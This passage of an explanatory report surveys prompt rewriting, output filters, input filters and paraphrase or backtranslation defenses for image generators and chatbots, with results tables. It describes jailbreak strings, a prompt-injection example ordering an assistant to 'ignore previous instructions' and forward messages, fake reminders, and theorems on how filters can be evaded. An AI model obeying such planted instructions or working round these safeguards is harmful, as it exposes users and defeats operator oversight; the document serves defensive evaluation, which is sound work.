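These figures don't isolate the effect of rewriting. ChatGPT passed 331 prompts to the image component, which refused 145 of them. OpenAI says this component includes an output classifier, among other things. If the classifier made all 145 refusals and was always right, 145 revised prompts still produced an image of a public figure, and rewriting alone would have failed for about 45% of the prompts it handled. If all 145 refusals were false positives, or came from a check on the text, rewriting alone would have failed for only about 1%.

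The 182 harmless pictures are just as ambiguous, because some of their prompts may never have led to a public figure's face. OpenAI notes that these prompts asked for public figures less explicitly than its synthetic prompts did.

OpenAI could have separated the effects of the two layers by running the same prompts with neither layer, with only the rewriter, with only the output filter, and with both. It would also have needed a set of harmless prompts, because a system that refused everything would have scored 0% on this test, the best possible result.

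### An output filter for sexual pictures

OpenAI built a separate output filter for what it calls "racy" pictures, meaning those with nudity or sexual content. The filter uses a small model to turn each picture's CLIP embedding into a safety score.

To label the training pictures, OpenAI first ran a text moderation tool on the prompts and gave each picture the label of its prompt. Some of the labels were wrong, because a prompt that looks unsafe can still produce a safe picture. OpenAI then scored the pictures themselves with a Microsoft image-recognition service, checked 1,024 of them by hand to choose a cutoff, and relabeled the data.

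The filter also missed pictures that were offensive only in a small area. To correct this, OpenAI pasted sexual images over 20% of the area of harmless pictures. It pasted harmless images into other copies in the same way, so that the filter couldn't simply learn to recognize pasted rectangles. It also had the filter examine three crops of each picture and use the most worrying score.

Each row of this table adds one change to the row above. OpenAI doesn't describe the test sets in detail, but "alpha" is also its name for the early trial, and "hard64" consists of 64 offensive pictures, many with only a small offensive area.

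| Version of the filter | Detected, alpha | Detected, hard64 | Detected, eval1 | False positives, eval1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from prompts | 73.5% | 1.6% | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 10.9% | 87.6% | 16.9% |
| Labels from pictures | 89.8% | 37.5% | 87.4% | 9.6% |
| More relabeled data | 92.5% | 48.4% | 88.2% | 10.6% |
| Pasted pictures | 92.5% | 64.1% | 88.1% | 10.4% |
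| Three crops | 93.9% | 78.1% | 88.1% | 10.4% |

Basing the labels on the pictures instead of the prompts cut false positives from 16.9% to 9.6%, which is direct evidence that prompts poorly predict what the generator will draw. On the hard set, the finished filter caught 50 of the 64 pictures, while the original caught one.

### Why most blocked pictures may be harmless

The filter's highest detection rate, 93.9%, looks good beside a false positive rate of 10.4%. But the first figure comes from the alpha set and the second from eval1, where the detection rate was 88.1%. An operator also needs to know how common sexual pictures are. If they make up a share r of all pictures, the filter detects a share d of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

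share of flagged pictures that are sexual = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

Suppose a service makes 100,000 pictures and 1% of them are sexual. With the mixed pair of rates, the filter catches 939 of the 1,000 sexual pictures. It also flags 10,296 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only 8.4% of the flagged pictures are sexual. With eval1's own detection rate, that share is 7.9%.

| Sexual pictures | Detection | False positives | Flagged pictures that are sexual |
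|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.9% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| 1% | 88.1% | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 93.9% | 10.4% | 69.3% |
| 1% | 93.9% | 1% | 48.7% |

When forbidden pictures are rare, reducing false positives helps users far more than raising the detection rate by a few points. The same is true of any detector that decides which prompts to rewrite. The harmless pictures in eval1 may have been unusually difficult, so the false positive rate in everyday use could be lower than 10.4%.

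A system can redraw a flagged picture instead of refusing the request. When DALL-E 3's filter detected a sexual picture, the system sent the same prompt to the generator again with a setting that used the filter to steer the drawing away from such content. In the example above, the system would draw about 11% more pictures, but most users with harmless requests would still get one. On prompts that tended to cause unintended sexual pictures, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7% at launch. OpenAI doesn't give the earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

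### Revising the prompt after seeing the picture

Iterative Prompt Refinement, or IPR, which Jeon and colleagues published in 2025, works as follows:

1. The generator draws a picture from the user's original prompt.
2. A vision-language model examines the picture together with that prompt. It either keeps the picture or writes a revised prompt.
3. If it revises, the generator draws a new picture, and step 2 repeats up to a fixed limit.
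4. At the limit, the user gets the last picture, whether or not the model would have kept it.

The model keeps no record of its earlier revisions. Training therefore takes less compute, but the model can't use information about which changes have already failed during a request.

To train it, the researchers took 3,390 harmful prompts from I2P, drew a picture from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and had GPT-4.1 decide whether to keep the picture or revise the prompt. They fine-tuned a small vision-language model on these decisions and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

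R = (1 − q) + βc

where q is the Q16 classifier's confidence that the picture is inappropriate, c is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the user's original prompt, and β sets how much the match counts. This corrects the flaw in POSI's reward, which compared the picture with the revised prompt. A revision earns the difference between the new picture's R and the old one's, while keeping the picture earns a fixed bonus of 0.3. The model therefore learns to revise only when it expects to gain more than the bonus.

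The researchers tested IPR on 300 prompts, 50 from each of six categories. BLIP is another measure of how well a picture matches the original prompt. The last column gives the share of requests for which the model kept a picture before reaching the limit.

| System | Inappropriate pictures | Match (BLIP) | Kept within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 49% | Not reported | Not applicable |
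| POSI | 24% | 0.230 | Not applicable |
| IPR, 3B model, one revision | 18% | 0.233 | 7.9% |
| IPR, 3B model, three revisions | 13% | 0.212 | 14.8% |
| IPR, 7B model, one revision | 19% | 0.245 | 36.8% |
| IPR, 7B model, three revisions | 16% | 0.239 | 89.0% |

A single revision with the picture in view worked better than POSI and kept the meaning at least as well. Further revisions made the pictures safer but less faithful to the request. As with POSI, Q16 helped both train and judge the model, so the safety gains may look larger than they are.

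The last column shows that the smaller model almost never accepted a picture, so 85% of its requests ended at the limit. These shares suggest that the smaller model needed about 3.7 pictures per request and the larger one about 2.0. The larger model costs more to run, but it needed about half as many pictures and stayed closer to what users asked for.

IPR also generates the harmful image before correcting it. That may be acceptable for a gory battle scene, but some images are illegal to create, so an operator who uses IPR still needs an input filter that refuses sexual requests involving children before generation starts.

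### Finding a nearby safe prompt and checking the result

SPOT searches in text first and draws later. With its default settings, it follows these steps:

1. A language model proposes 16 rewrites. SPOT compares them with the current prompt and keeps the one with the best balance of risk and distance from the user's prompt.
2. It searches again from the winner, for up to three rounds, and stops early once the estimated risk is 0.05 or less.
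3. The generator draws one picture from the chosen prompt.
4. A safety-trained vision-language model scores the picture. If the risk is 0.05 or less, the user gets it.
5. Otherwise SPOT starts again from the user's prompt, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Both models score risk by answering a multiple-choice question in which A means safe and B means unsafe. The score is p(B) / (p(A) + p(B)), where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. A score passes the 0.05 threshold only if "safe" is at least 19 times as probable as "unsafe".

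Lee and colleagues tested how well the text score predicts the picture score. They generated pictures from 1,000 harmful prompts without rewriting them, and only 4.4% of the pictures passed. Nine pictures passed among the ten prompts with the lowest text risk, but only 36 did among the lowest 100. The text score is useful for choosing which prompt to try, but an operator shouldn't rely on it to approve a picture.

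Searching in text is also faster. SPOT took an average of 0.38 seconds per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 1.93 seconds when it generated and checked images throughout the search. With the larger SDXL generator, the times were 0.58 and 2.51 seconds. These averages come from a machine with eight H100 GPUs processing thousands of prompts, so a single user might wait longer. Lee and colleagues also found SPOT 22.4% faster than VALOR and 61.1% faster than IPR.

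SPOT needed 1.78 attempts on average, and 96.4% of prompts produced an approved picture. For the other 3.6%, it returned the last picture even though the check had rejected it. An operator should refuse these requests instead. The judges found 4% of SPOT's pictures inappropriate on the main test set. The unapproved pictures might account for much of that 4%, although the paper doesn't establish this.

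### Rewriters and input filters on the same prompts

Lee and colleagues' comparison of safety rewriters also included two input filters. One of them, *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024), compares the prompt's embedding with those of a list of forbidden concepts and blocks the request if it is too close to any of them. The operator can add a concept, such as a new president's name, without retraining the filter. Because a blocked prompt never reaches the generator, this kind of protection takes the least computation.

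The table shows the share of inappropriate pictures for the two filters, IPR, and the other rewriters. The last column measures how well the pictures match harmless captions. For the input filters, it covers only the captions they let through.

| System | Type | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | Match (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51% | 36% | 52% | 33.42 |
| Latent Guard | Input filter | 6% | 16% | 10% | 33.26 |
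| GuardT2I | Input filter | 7% | 9% | 11% | 33.20 |
| POSI | Rewriter, text only | 16% | 15% | 19% | 28.49 |
| VALOR | Rewriter that can check pictures | 16% | 18% | 18% | 33.28 |
| IPR | Rewriter that checks pictures | 8% | 8% | 9% | 30.10 |
| SPOT | Rewriter that checks pictures | 4% | 6% | 4% | 33.36 |

Among the systems that use only text, the input filters generally prevented more harm than POSI, which makes sense because a rewritten request can still produce a harmful picture. But the filters also blocked many harmless captions, about a third of them in one case. IPR prevented about as much harm as the filters and always returned a picture, but it left only 54.9% of the harmless captions unchanged, far fewer than VALOR or SPOT.

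Some of the scores depend on the test set. Latent Guard did much better on CoProV2 than on I2P, perhaps because CoProV2 appears to be a successor to CoPro, the set Latent Guard's developers built to train it. Lee and colleagues also chose SPOT's settings on CoProV2, but SPOT also had the lowest rates on the other two sets and with two other generators.

The comparison doesn't include output filtering on its own, where the system would generate a picture from the user's unchanged prompt and withhold it if it failed a check. SPOT's results suggest that using its check this way would block nearly all pictures from harmful prompts, since only 4.4% of them passed without rewriting. Many of those refusals would be unnecessary, because the judges found only about half of such pictures inappropriate. With rewriting, 96.4% of the prompts led to an approved picture.

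This suggests that in a system like SPOT, the picture check provides most of the safety, while rewriting lets the user get a picture instead of a refusal. An operator who only wants to prevent harm may not need a rewriter. The case for adding one is stronger if the operator also wants to serve careless users, or harmless users whose prompts look suspicious.

Most of these test prompts ask for harmful content openly. Lee and colleagues also tested SPOT on prompts from four automated attack methods, and its rate of inappropriate pictures rose from 4% to at most 6%. They didn't test the input filters on those prompts, so the results don't show which approach best resists adversarial requests.

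### When two layers multiply their protection

A system with a rewriter and an output filter fails only when both of them fail on the same request:

P(both fail) = P(rewriter fails) × P(filter fails, given that the rewriter failed)

Suppose a rewriter leaves 20% of adversarial requests harmful, and an output filter misses 10% of harmful pictures. If the failures are independent, 2% of the requests get through. But the harmful pictures that remain after rewriting may be the hardest to judge, because the rewriter has toned down the requests without making them harmless. If the filter misses 40% of those pictures, 8% of the requests get through instead of 2%.

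The two layers can also fail together because they share a blind spot. If the operator's policy doesn't mention a type of harm, neither the rewriter's instructions nor the filter's training data will cover it. Using two versions of the same underlying model carries a similar risk. SPOT scores both text and pictures with models from the Qwen2.5-VL family, and Lee and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.75 between the two scores. Much of this correlation is desirable, since a more dangerous prompt should usually lead to a more dangerous picture, so it doesn't measure how often the two models make the same mistake.

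Jeon and colleagues tested IPR both alone and with generators that had their own safeguards, so the results allow a rough check of how safeguards combine. SLD, which comes in four strengths, steers the generator away from harmful content during image generation, while ESD retrains the generator to remove certain concepts. The third column below gives the expected rate if each safeguard removed the same fraction of harmful pictures with or without the other. IPR alone left 13%.

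| Generator's safeguard | Alone | Expected with IPR | Measured with IPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, weak | 39% | 10% | 10% |
| SLD, medium | 29% | 8% | 8% |
| SLD, strong | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| SLD, maximum | 18% | 5% | 10% |
| ESD | 24% | 6% | 12% |

The weaker versions of SLD worked as well with IPR as would be expected if the two safeguards were independent. The stronger versions left up to twice as many inappropriate pictures as expected, and ESD left about twice as many. Some of those pictures may be harmless ones that the judges wrongly flagged, which no safeguard could remove. But an operator who multiplies the failure rates of two strong layers may still overestimate the protection. None of these safeguards is an output filter, so an operator should measure the specific combination they plan to use.

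The four test runs that would have clarified OpenAI's results also work here. In an invented example, an operator sends 1,000 adversarial prompts through each version of the system and counts the harmful pictures that reach the user:

| Layers switched on | Harmful pictures delivered |
|---|---|
| Neither | 600 |
| Rewriter only | 120 |
| Output filter only | 60 |
| Both | 40 |

The rewriter alone leaves one-fifth of the harmful pictures, and the filter alone leaves one-tenth. If the two layers failed independently, using both would leave 600 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 12. The measured total is 40, so the layers often fail on the same requests, and the operator should look at those 40 pictures to find out why. The filter alone reduces the total to 60, so adding the rewriter prevents only 20 more. If the rewriter also distorts many harmless requests, it may not be worth keeping as a safety measure.

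A safeguard that rarely fails on a single request can still give a determined user a good chance of getting past it. If it fails on 2% of attempts, 50 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Operators should therefore log rewrites as well as refusals, count both for each account, and slow down or suspend accounts with too many.

Current products still have this problem. OpenAI says its protection has several layers, combining automated moderation with human review (InternetUA, *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок*, 2026). In October 2026, security researchers reported that they could get recent image models from OpenAI and Google to produce nude pictures despite the models' safeguards (gen-ai.news, *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes*, 2026).

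### What theory says about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient filter outside the model can reliably prevent harmful outputs. Their theorems cover filters that block prompts, block outputs, or change prompts. The last kind is the closest to a rewriter.

The result on blocking prompts relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until somebody has done a set amount of computing. The researchers construct a model that has enough time to solve the puzzle and recover a hidden harmful request. A filter that must run much faster than the model doesn't have enough time, so it can't tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

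This result depends on the cryptography and also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model, that it can't use the model's internal workings, and that the model behaves as the proof requires. The researchers admit that the model they construct may be contrived, but they point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks.

The assumption about speed doesn't fit every image service. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote the prompts for DALL-E 3, and a large language model may use as much computation on a request as the image generator does. An ordinary image generator also can't do the long calculation that a time-lock puzzle requires. The theorem is more relevant to newer image models that are part of a general reasoning model, especially if the operator puts a small filter that uses little computation in front of them.

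For filters that change the prompt, the proof uses watermarks, which are hidden signals in a text that survive a certain set of edits. If such a watermark exists, an attacker can hide a harmful request in the same way, and it will survive any filter limited to those edits. A rewriter could avoid this by making larger changes, such as writing an entirely new prompt, but it may then lose more of the user's request. Ball and colleagues note that nobody yet has a watermark that provably survives every edit that preserves meaning, so the theorem sets no fixed limit on real rewriters.

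The theorem on output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It assumes instead that harm is difficult to recognize from the output, and the researchers say that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. Their example of harm that is difficult to recognize is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A nude picture is much easier to recognize, although OpenAI's results show that even sexual content takes work to detect. A realistic photograph of an explosion that never happened is closer to the theorem's assumption, because the filter would need information about the world as well as the picture.

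These theorems prove that no filter can protect every possible model, but they leave open whether a filter will fail on a particular one. They give operators a reason not to promise complete protection and to use a generator that has its own safety training.

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, two of the same researchers, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), also study whether correcting a bad input is easier than detecting it. A detecting defense must flag any input the model would answer incorrectly, while a correcting defense can either flag the input or compute a correct answer itself.

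For classification, where each input has one right answer, detecting errors and correcting them are equally powerful defenses. A defender who can detect errors returns the model's answer unless they detect one. A defender who can correct errors can also detect them by comparing the corrected answer with the model's and flagging any difference.

The comparison fails for generation because two different answers can both be right, as with two good pictures of a cat. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which correction is possible but detection isn't. If the original training used K examples, a correcting defender needs only about √K new ones, while a detecting defender fails even with far more than K.

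The task is a mathematical construction with coded levels of difficulty, and the proof requires several advanced forms of cryptography. It also assumes an honest trainer, whereas Ball and colleagues assume that the model may be untrustworthy, so the two papers don't contradict each other. More importantly for image services, "correcting" means computing a valid answer, which isn't necessarily harmless, rather than rewriting a prompt. The theorem shows that a defense can sometimes repair what it can't detect, but it gives no reason to expect this of a language model that softens prompts. Every system in Lee and colleagues' comparison that rewrites selectively still depends on a detector to decide when to rewrite.

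## Rewriting prompts in text chatbots

A chatbot's language model can refuse a harmful request, whereas most image generators draw whatever the revised prompt describes. A chatbot's rewriter can therefore restate the request in plain words for the model to answer or refuse, and doesn't have to make every request harmless.

A chatbot can also offer a substitute openly, so the user knows what changed. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, quotes an example from Anthropic's instructions to its chatbot Claude. A parent asks for a birthday banner with a very fast blue hedgehog, and Claude replies that it can't draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison tried the request and got much the same reply.

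Some requests are too dangerous to reinterpret. Under the child-safety rules in Anthropic's published system prompt for one Claude model, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude must refuse a request if it notices itself mentally reframing it to make it appropriate.

Silent rewriting is harder to notice in text than in images. A user who asked DALL-E 3 for LeBron James could see that the face was wrong. If a rewriter changes a question, the user gets a fluent answer to a slightly different question and is less likely to notice, because people usually ask questions they can't already answer.

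### Paraphrasing to break up adversarial strings

By 2023, researchers could automatically generate strings of apparent nonsense that made chatbots answer harmful requests. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a simple defense:

1. ChatGPT receives the user's prompt with the instruction to paraphrase it, in at most 100 tokens.
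2. The target model receives only the paraphrase.
3. The target model answers or refuses.

The paraphrase usually keeps the request and loses the nonsense, so the target model sees a plainly harmful question. The table shows how often three small models complied:

| Model | With the string | With the string, then paraphrased | Harmful request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
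| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which rarely refused anything. Alpaca improved slightly because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

Paraphrasing ordinary instructions lowered answer quality by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answered a question instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

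Jain and colleagues therefore thought it more realistic to paraphrase only the prompts that a detector flags. Their detector looked for improbable text and wrongly flagged about one ordinary prompt in ten. That would be too many to block, but an operator might accept paraphrasing them. The researchers also showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphraser can get a string through it unchanged.

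### Where a paraphrased question goes wrong

In an invented example, a user asks, "My chicken soup thawed overnight in the fridge. Can I refreeze it without boiling it again? Start with yes or no." The paraphraser rewrites this as, "How can I safely freeze chicken soup again after defrosting it?"

| In the original | In the paraphrase | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The soup thawed in the fridge | It defrosted somewhere | The model has to allow for soup left on the counter |
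| Can I skip the boiling? | How can I do it safely? | The model recommends a method instead of judging the user's plan |
| Start with yes or no | Missing | The answer opens with advice |

The model would answer the original question, "Yes. Soup that thawed in the fridge is safe to refreeze, though the texture may suffer," but it answers the paraphrase, "Bring the soup to a boil, cool it quickly and then freeze it."

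The second answer is sensible advice for soup with an unknown history, but it leads this user to boil the soup for no reason. The only clue that the prompt was rewritten is the missing "yes" or "no", and the user will probably blame the model for that. In a question about medicine, losing a detail such as a child's weight could be dangerous.

An operator can catch these slips with the same fact-by-fact comparison that works for image prompts.

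### Guessing the request from the answer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, rewrote the prompt only to test it. An attacker can disguise a request, but a harmful answer tends to reveal what the request was. Their method has four steps:

1. The target model drafts an answer to the user's prompt. If the draft is a refusal, the user gets a refusal.
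2. Another language model reads only the draft and guesses the request behind it. If several requests are possible, it picks the most harmful.
3. The system checks whether the guess fits the draft. If it doesn't, the user gets the draft.
4. The target model responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the user's request too. Otherwise the user gets the draft from step 1.

Step 3 uses the average log-probability of the draft's first N tokens:

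l = (1/N) Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁)

Here S′ is the guessed request and Oᵢ is the draft's i-th token. The system discards the guess if l is below −2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token if the logarithm is natural.

For the soup question, the guess might be "How do I refreeze soup?" The model wouldn't refuse that, so the user would get the answer to the original question, including the part about the fridge.

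The researchers tested the method on 50 harmful requests, disguised in several ways. These are the shares it stopped:

| Target model and attack | No defense | Paraphrase | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, nonsense string | 8% | 84% | 98% |
| Vicuna, more natural wording | 4% | 30% | 96% |
| Vicuna, attacker adapts to the defense | 8% | 4% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5, attacker adapts to the defense | 36% | 64% | 76% |

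Paraphrasing worked well against nonsense text but poorly against attacks in natural language, because a good paraphrase keeps the prompt's meaning, including the part that disguises the harmful request. The figures probably overstate the protection from both methods, because GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10 and the researchers counted any score below 10 as a success for the defense.

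Backtranslation barely affected GPT-3.5's answers to ordinary questions, lowering their average quality from 8.71 to 8.60 out of 10. Vicuna's average fell further, from 6.80 to 6.34, and to 6.11 without the check in step 3, because bad guesses caused wrongful refusals. The method also roughly doubled Vicuna's average response time on ordinary questions, from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the second response after 20 tokens, enough to recognize most refusals, cut the time to 50 seconds. The operator still can't show the answer word by word as the model writes it, because the check needs a finished draft.

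### Rewriting for a better answer

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, built a rewriter, BPO, to improve answers in general, much as image rewriters improve pictures. They trained it as follows:

1. They collected prompts from four public datasets, each with one answer that people or an AI judge had preferred and one they had rejected.
2. ChatGPT compared the two answers and rewrote the prompt to ask explicitly for whatever made the better one better.
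3. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on about 14,000 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. It could then rewrite new prompts without seeing any answers.

GPT-4 judged whether answers to the rewritten or the original prompts were better. With GPT-3.5 answering, BPO's rewritten prompts won more often than they lost, by an average of 22.0 percentage points over four test sets. The margin was 10.1 points for GPT-4 and 8.8 for Claude 2. When GPT-3.5 rewrote its own prompts without being trained for the task, the margin was only 4.6 points, and on one test set its prompts lost 55.6% of comparisons and won 36.9%. BPO often adds requests for explanations, so some of its advantage may come from the judge's preference for fuller answers.

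BPO also changes requests that look unsafe. The rewritten prompt may emphasize that the answer should be harmless, or ask for related harmless advice instead. That could help a careless user, but a nurse with a serious question about overdoses might get general advice about taking medicines safely.

BPO's worst fault appeared when users asked for summaries. It tended to rewrite the passage as well as the instruction, so the chatbot could accurately summarize the altered passage instead of the original. An operator should separate quoted material from the instruction and rewrite only the instruction.

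A rewriter also needs tuning for how the chatbot produces its answers. Some systems generate several answers and then pick the best or take a majority vote, and the prompt wording that gives the best single answer may not be the best for them. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) finds that ignoring this can make the answers fit users' preferences substantially worse.

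### Evidence from newer models

The models in those studies are now several generations old. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defenses on six somewhat newer small models. They used plainly worded unsafe questions, without adversarial strings. In "Self-Paraphrase", the model restates the question before answering. "Self-Reminder" leaves the question alone and adds safety instructions around it. The table shows the share of unsafe questions that each model failed to refuse:

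| Model | No defense | Self-Paraphrase | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 24.1% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 21.0% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 31.5% | 3.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 31.2% | 27.8% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 19.1% | 18.5% |

Paraphrasing made five of the six models less safe. Zhang and colleagues think it often preserves the harmful intent, and it may also soften the wording that would have prompted a refusal. This doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues' findings, because their paraphraser had a nonsense string to remove and most harmful questions don't contain one.

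Paraphrasing prompts made the models much worse at ordinary tasks. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 18% and Qwen2's from 54% to 19%. A paraphrase can easily drop an instruction such as "start with yes or no". Llama's accuracy on school math problems fell from 81% to 64%.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test backtranslation. The closest method they tested was Self-Exam, in which the model checks its own answer without changing the question. It hardly affected accuracy but prevented few unsafe answers. It also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions containing alarming words from 4.8% to 19.2%.

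Results also vary a lot between models. *PandaGuard* (2025), a study of 12 defenses and 49 models, reports trade-offs between safety, cost and performance. It also finds that automated safety judges can be unreliable, so small differences between defenses deserve little weight. In *SoK* (2026), Mia, Wu and colleagues tested defenses on Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3.5-4B, and again found that the effect depended heavily on the model and the attack. They argue that operators should measure how much a defense adds to the refusals a modern model already makes.

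These are reasons not to paraphrase every prompt by default. But the detailed results come from small models, and a leading model might paraphrase far more accurately.

### Removing planted instructions from documents

Mia and colleagues also found that a chatbot's final answer can be safe even when its planning, memory or use of tools was unsafe. This matters for assistants that read web pages and email, because an attacker can plant instructions in that material (prompt injection). A cleaner rewrites the material but not the user's request. The provider can run it, or a user can clean a downloaded document before giving it to a chatbot, as *PISanitizer* (2025) points out.

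*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that sorts spam. If an email contains an order to ignore previous instructions and forward all messages, a cleaner that filters the assistant's input should delete the order and keep the rest. But the order is good evidence that the email is malicious, so deleting it without marking the deletion makes the email harder for the assistant to classify.

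In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check the text token by token, remove every instruction addressed to an AI system, harmful or not, and pass the rest to the assistant. Because the model removes all such instructions, they could train it on ordinary examples instead of collecting attacks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, the share of successful attacks fell from 34% to 3%, and the assistant did its ordinary tasks as well as before. That rate is still too high for an assistant that can send money without asking, and Ball and colleagues' theorems give reason to doubt that any cleaner will reach zero for every model.

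Other cleaners work by instructing a language model. The one in *CausalArmor* (2026) receives the user's request and keeps only facts relevant to it, without explaining what it removed. If it removes a relevant fact by mistake, the assistant gets no indication that anything is missing.

*VIGIL* (2026) uses blunter rules to clean the descriptions of an assistant's tools. Its cleaner has to delete any sentence that contains a word such as "must", "should" or "please", but it keeps formal documentation of a tool's inputs. For example, the cleaner could delete "Times must be in UTC" from the description of a room-booking tool, and the assistant might then book the wrong hour.

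*SPILLWAY* (2026) removes suspicious passages using fixed rules, without a language model, and leaves a placeholder where each one was. One rule covers claims that a payee's bank account has changed. If a supplier really has changed banks, the rule hides a true and important fact, but the placeholder at least lets the assistant tell the user that something is missing. A separate layer blocks harmful actions in case a planted instruction gets through.

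### Text added to the user's message

An operator can also keep the user's words and add its own. Self-Reminder, a research method from 2023, puts an instruction before the user's question and another after it. In the version that *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reproduces, both instructions tell the model to be "a responsible ChatGPT".

The reminder leaves the user's question unchanged, but it can still affect the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Self-Reminder barely changed instruction-following, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on school math problems from 81% to 48%. Mistral's accuracy fell only from 55% to 54%. Operators should therefore test a reminder on ordinary tasks as well as unsafe ones, and test it again when the model changes.

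Anthropic adds reminders to some conversations in Claude's apps. The Opus 5 system prompt, dated November 9, 2026, lists six: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. Anthropic may send one "when a classifier fires or another condition is met", but the prompt doesn't specify what triggers each one. It explains the purpose only of long_conversation_reminder, which Anthropic appends to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions in long conversations.

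Placing the reminder in the user's message creates a security problem because users can type fake reminders. The prompt therefore includes an instruction to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message, and a statement that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions. If Claude follows this rule, a fake reminder can at most make it stricter. Anthropic is also testing a cleaner option for developers, in which system messages apply to a single turn and stay separate from the user's text.

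The long conversation reminder has drawn the most detailed objections. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, quotes a version that told Claude to avoid praise, evaluate the user's ideas critically and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. Users could see the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning. They complained that Claude turned cold mid-conversation and seemed to be checking them for mental illness. One said every long conversation became a discussion of the reminder.

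Fitzgerald's article is an opinion piece that relies on unnamed users, so it doesn't establish how common these reactions were or whether anyone suffered the psychological harm it describes. The complaint about timing is still valid, because an instruction added midway through a conversation can change the tone for no reason the user can see. The November prompt contains a similar rule about mental health that applies from the first message. The prompt also includes an instruction not to mistake reasonable disagreement for a loss of contact with reality.

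There are good reasons to guide such conversations. Anthropic says it wants Claude to direct people with suicidal thoughts toward human support, and it uses both training and product features to do this. But outsiders can check only some of the instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and uses unpublished versions in other chats. Willison also found Claude following rules that weren't in the published prompt, and Claude told him they came from text added for particular features. Claude may have been guessing, but its explanation fits what Anthropic says.

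The gaps make odd behavior hard to explain. When Claude kept telling users to go to sleep, two outside experts gave Fortune (2026) different explanations. One thought Claude was reflecting the many books it was trained on that discuss people's need for sleep, while the other suspected a hidden system prompt.

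## Telling users that their prompt was changed

A published system prompt describes an operator's general instructions but doesn't show how the rewriter changed a particular request. Someone whose picture came out wrong needs that information, and operators differ widely in how much of it they reveal.

| Degree of disclosure | What the user learns | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Guess from the picture |
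| General notice | The service may rewrite prompts | Decide whether to use the service |
| Revised prompt on request | The exact text, after asking for it | Look for the cause of a bad picture |
| Revised prompt always shown | The exact text, every time | Notice a change they didn't suspect |
| Editable revised prompt | The text before the generator gets it | Correct it before paying for a picture |
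| Off switch | Nothing more | Send their own words |

Most of this scale concerns what users are told about rewriting, but an off switch concerns whether they can stop it. A service can offer the switch and still hide the revised prompts from everyone who leaves rewriting on.

A general notice that prompts may be rewritten takes the operator almost no effort, but it doesn't help a user work out whether the rewriter or the generator spoiled a particular picture. Showing the rewritten prompt on request helps users who already suspect a change, but not those who mistake a softened picture for an accurate one, since they have no reason to ask.

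### What current products reveal

Urman and colleagues report that revised prompts are visible through companies' APIs but not on their web interfaces, and that end users typically can't disable rewriting. If a developer builds an app on such an API, the app's users see the revised prompt only if the developer chooses to display it.

| Product | Revised prompt | Way to avoid rewriting |
|---|---|---|
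| DALL-E 3 on Azure (retired) | Always returned | None |
| OpenAI's image generation tool | Returned | None among the listed options |
| OpenAI's Image API, GPT Image models | Not returned | The developer calls the image model directly |
| Imagen 3 and 4 | Returned if the original has fewer than 30 words | Off switch |
| xAI's image API | Empty since about March 2026 | None in the overview page |
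| Consumer web apps | Not shown | Usually none |

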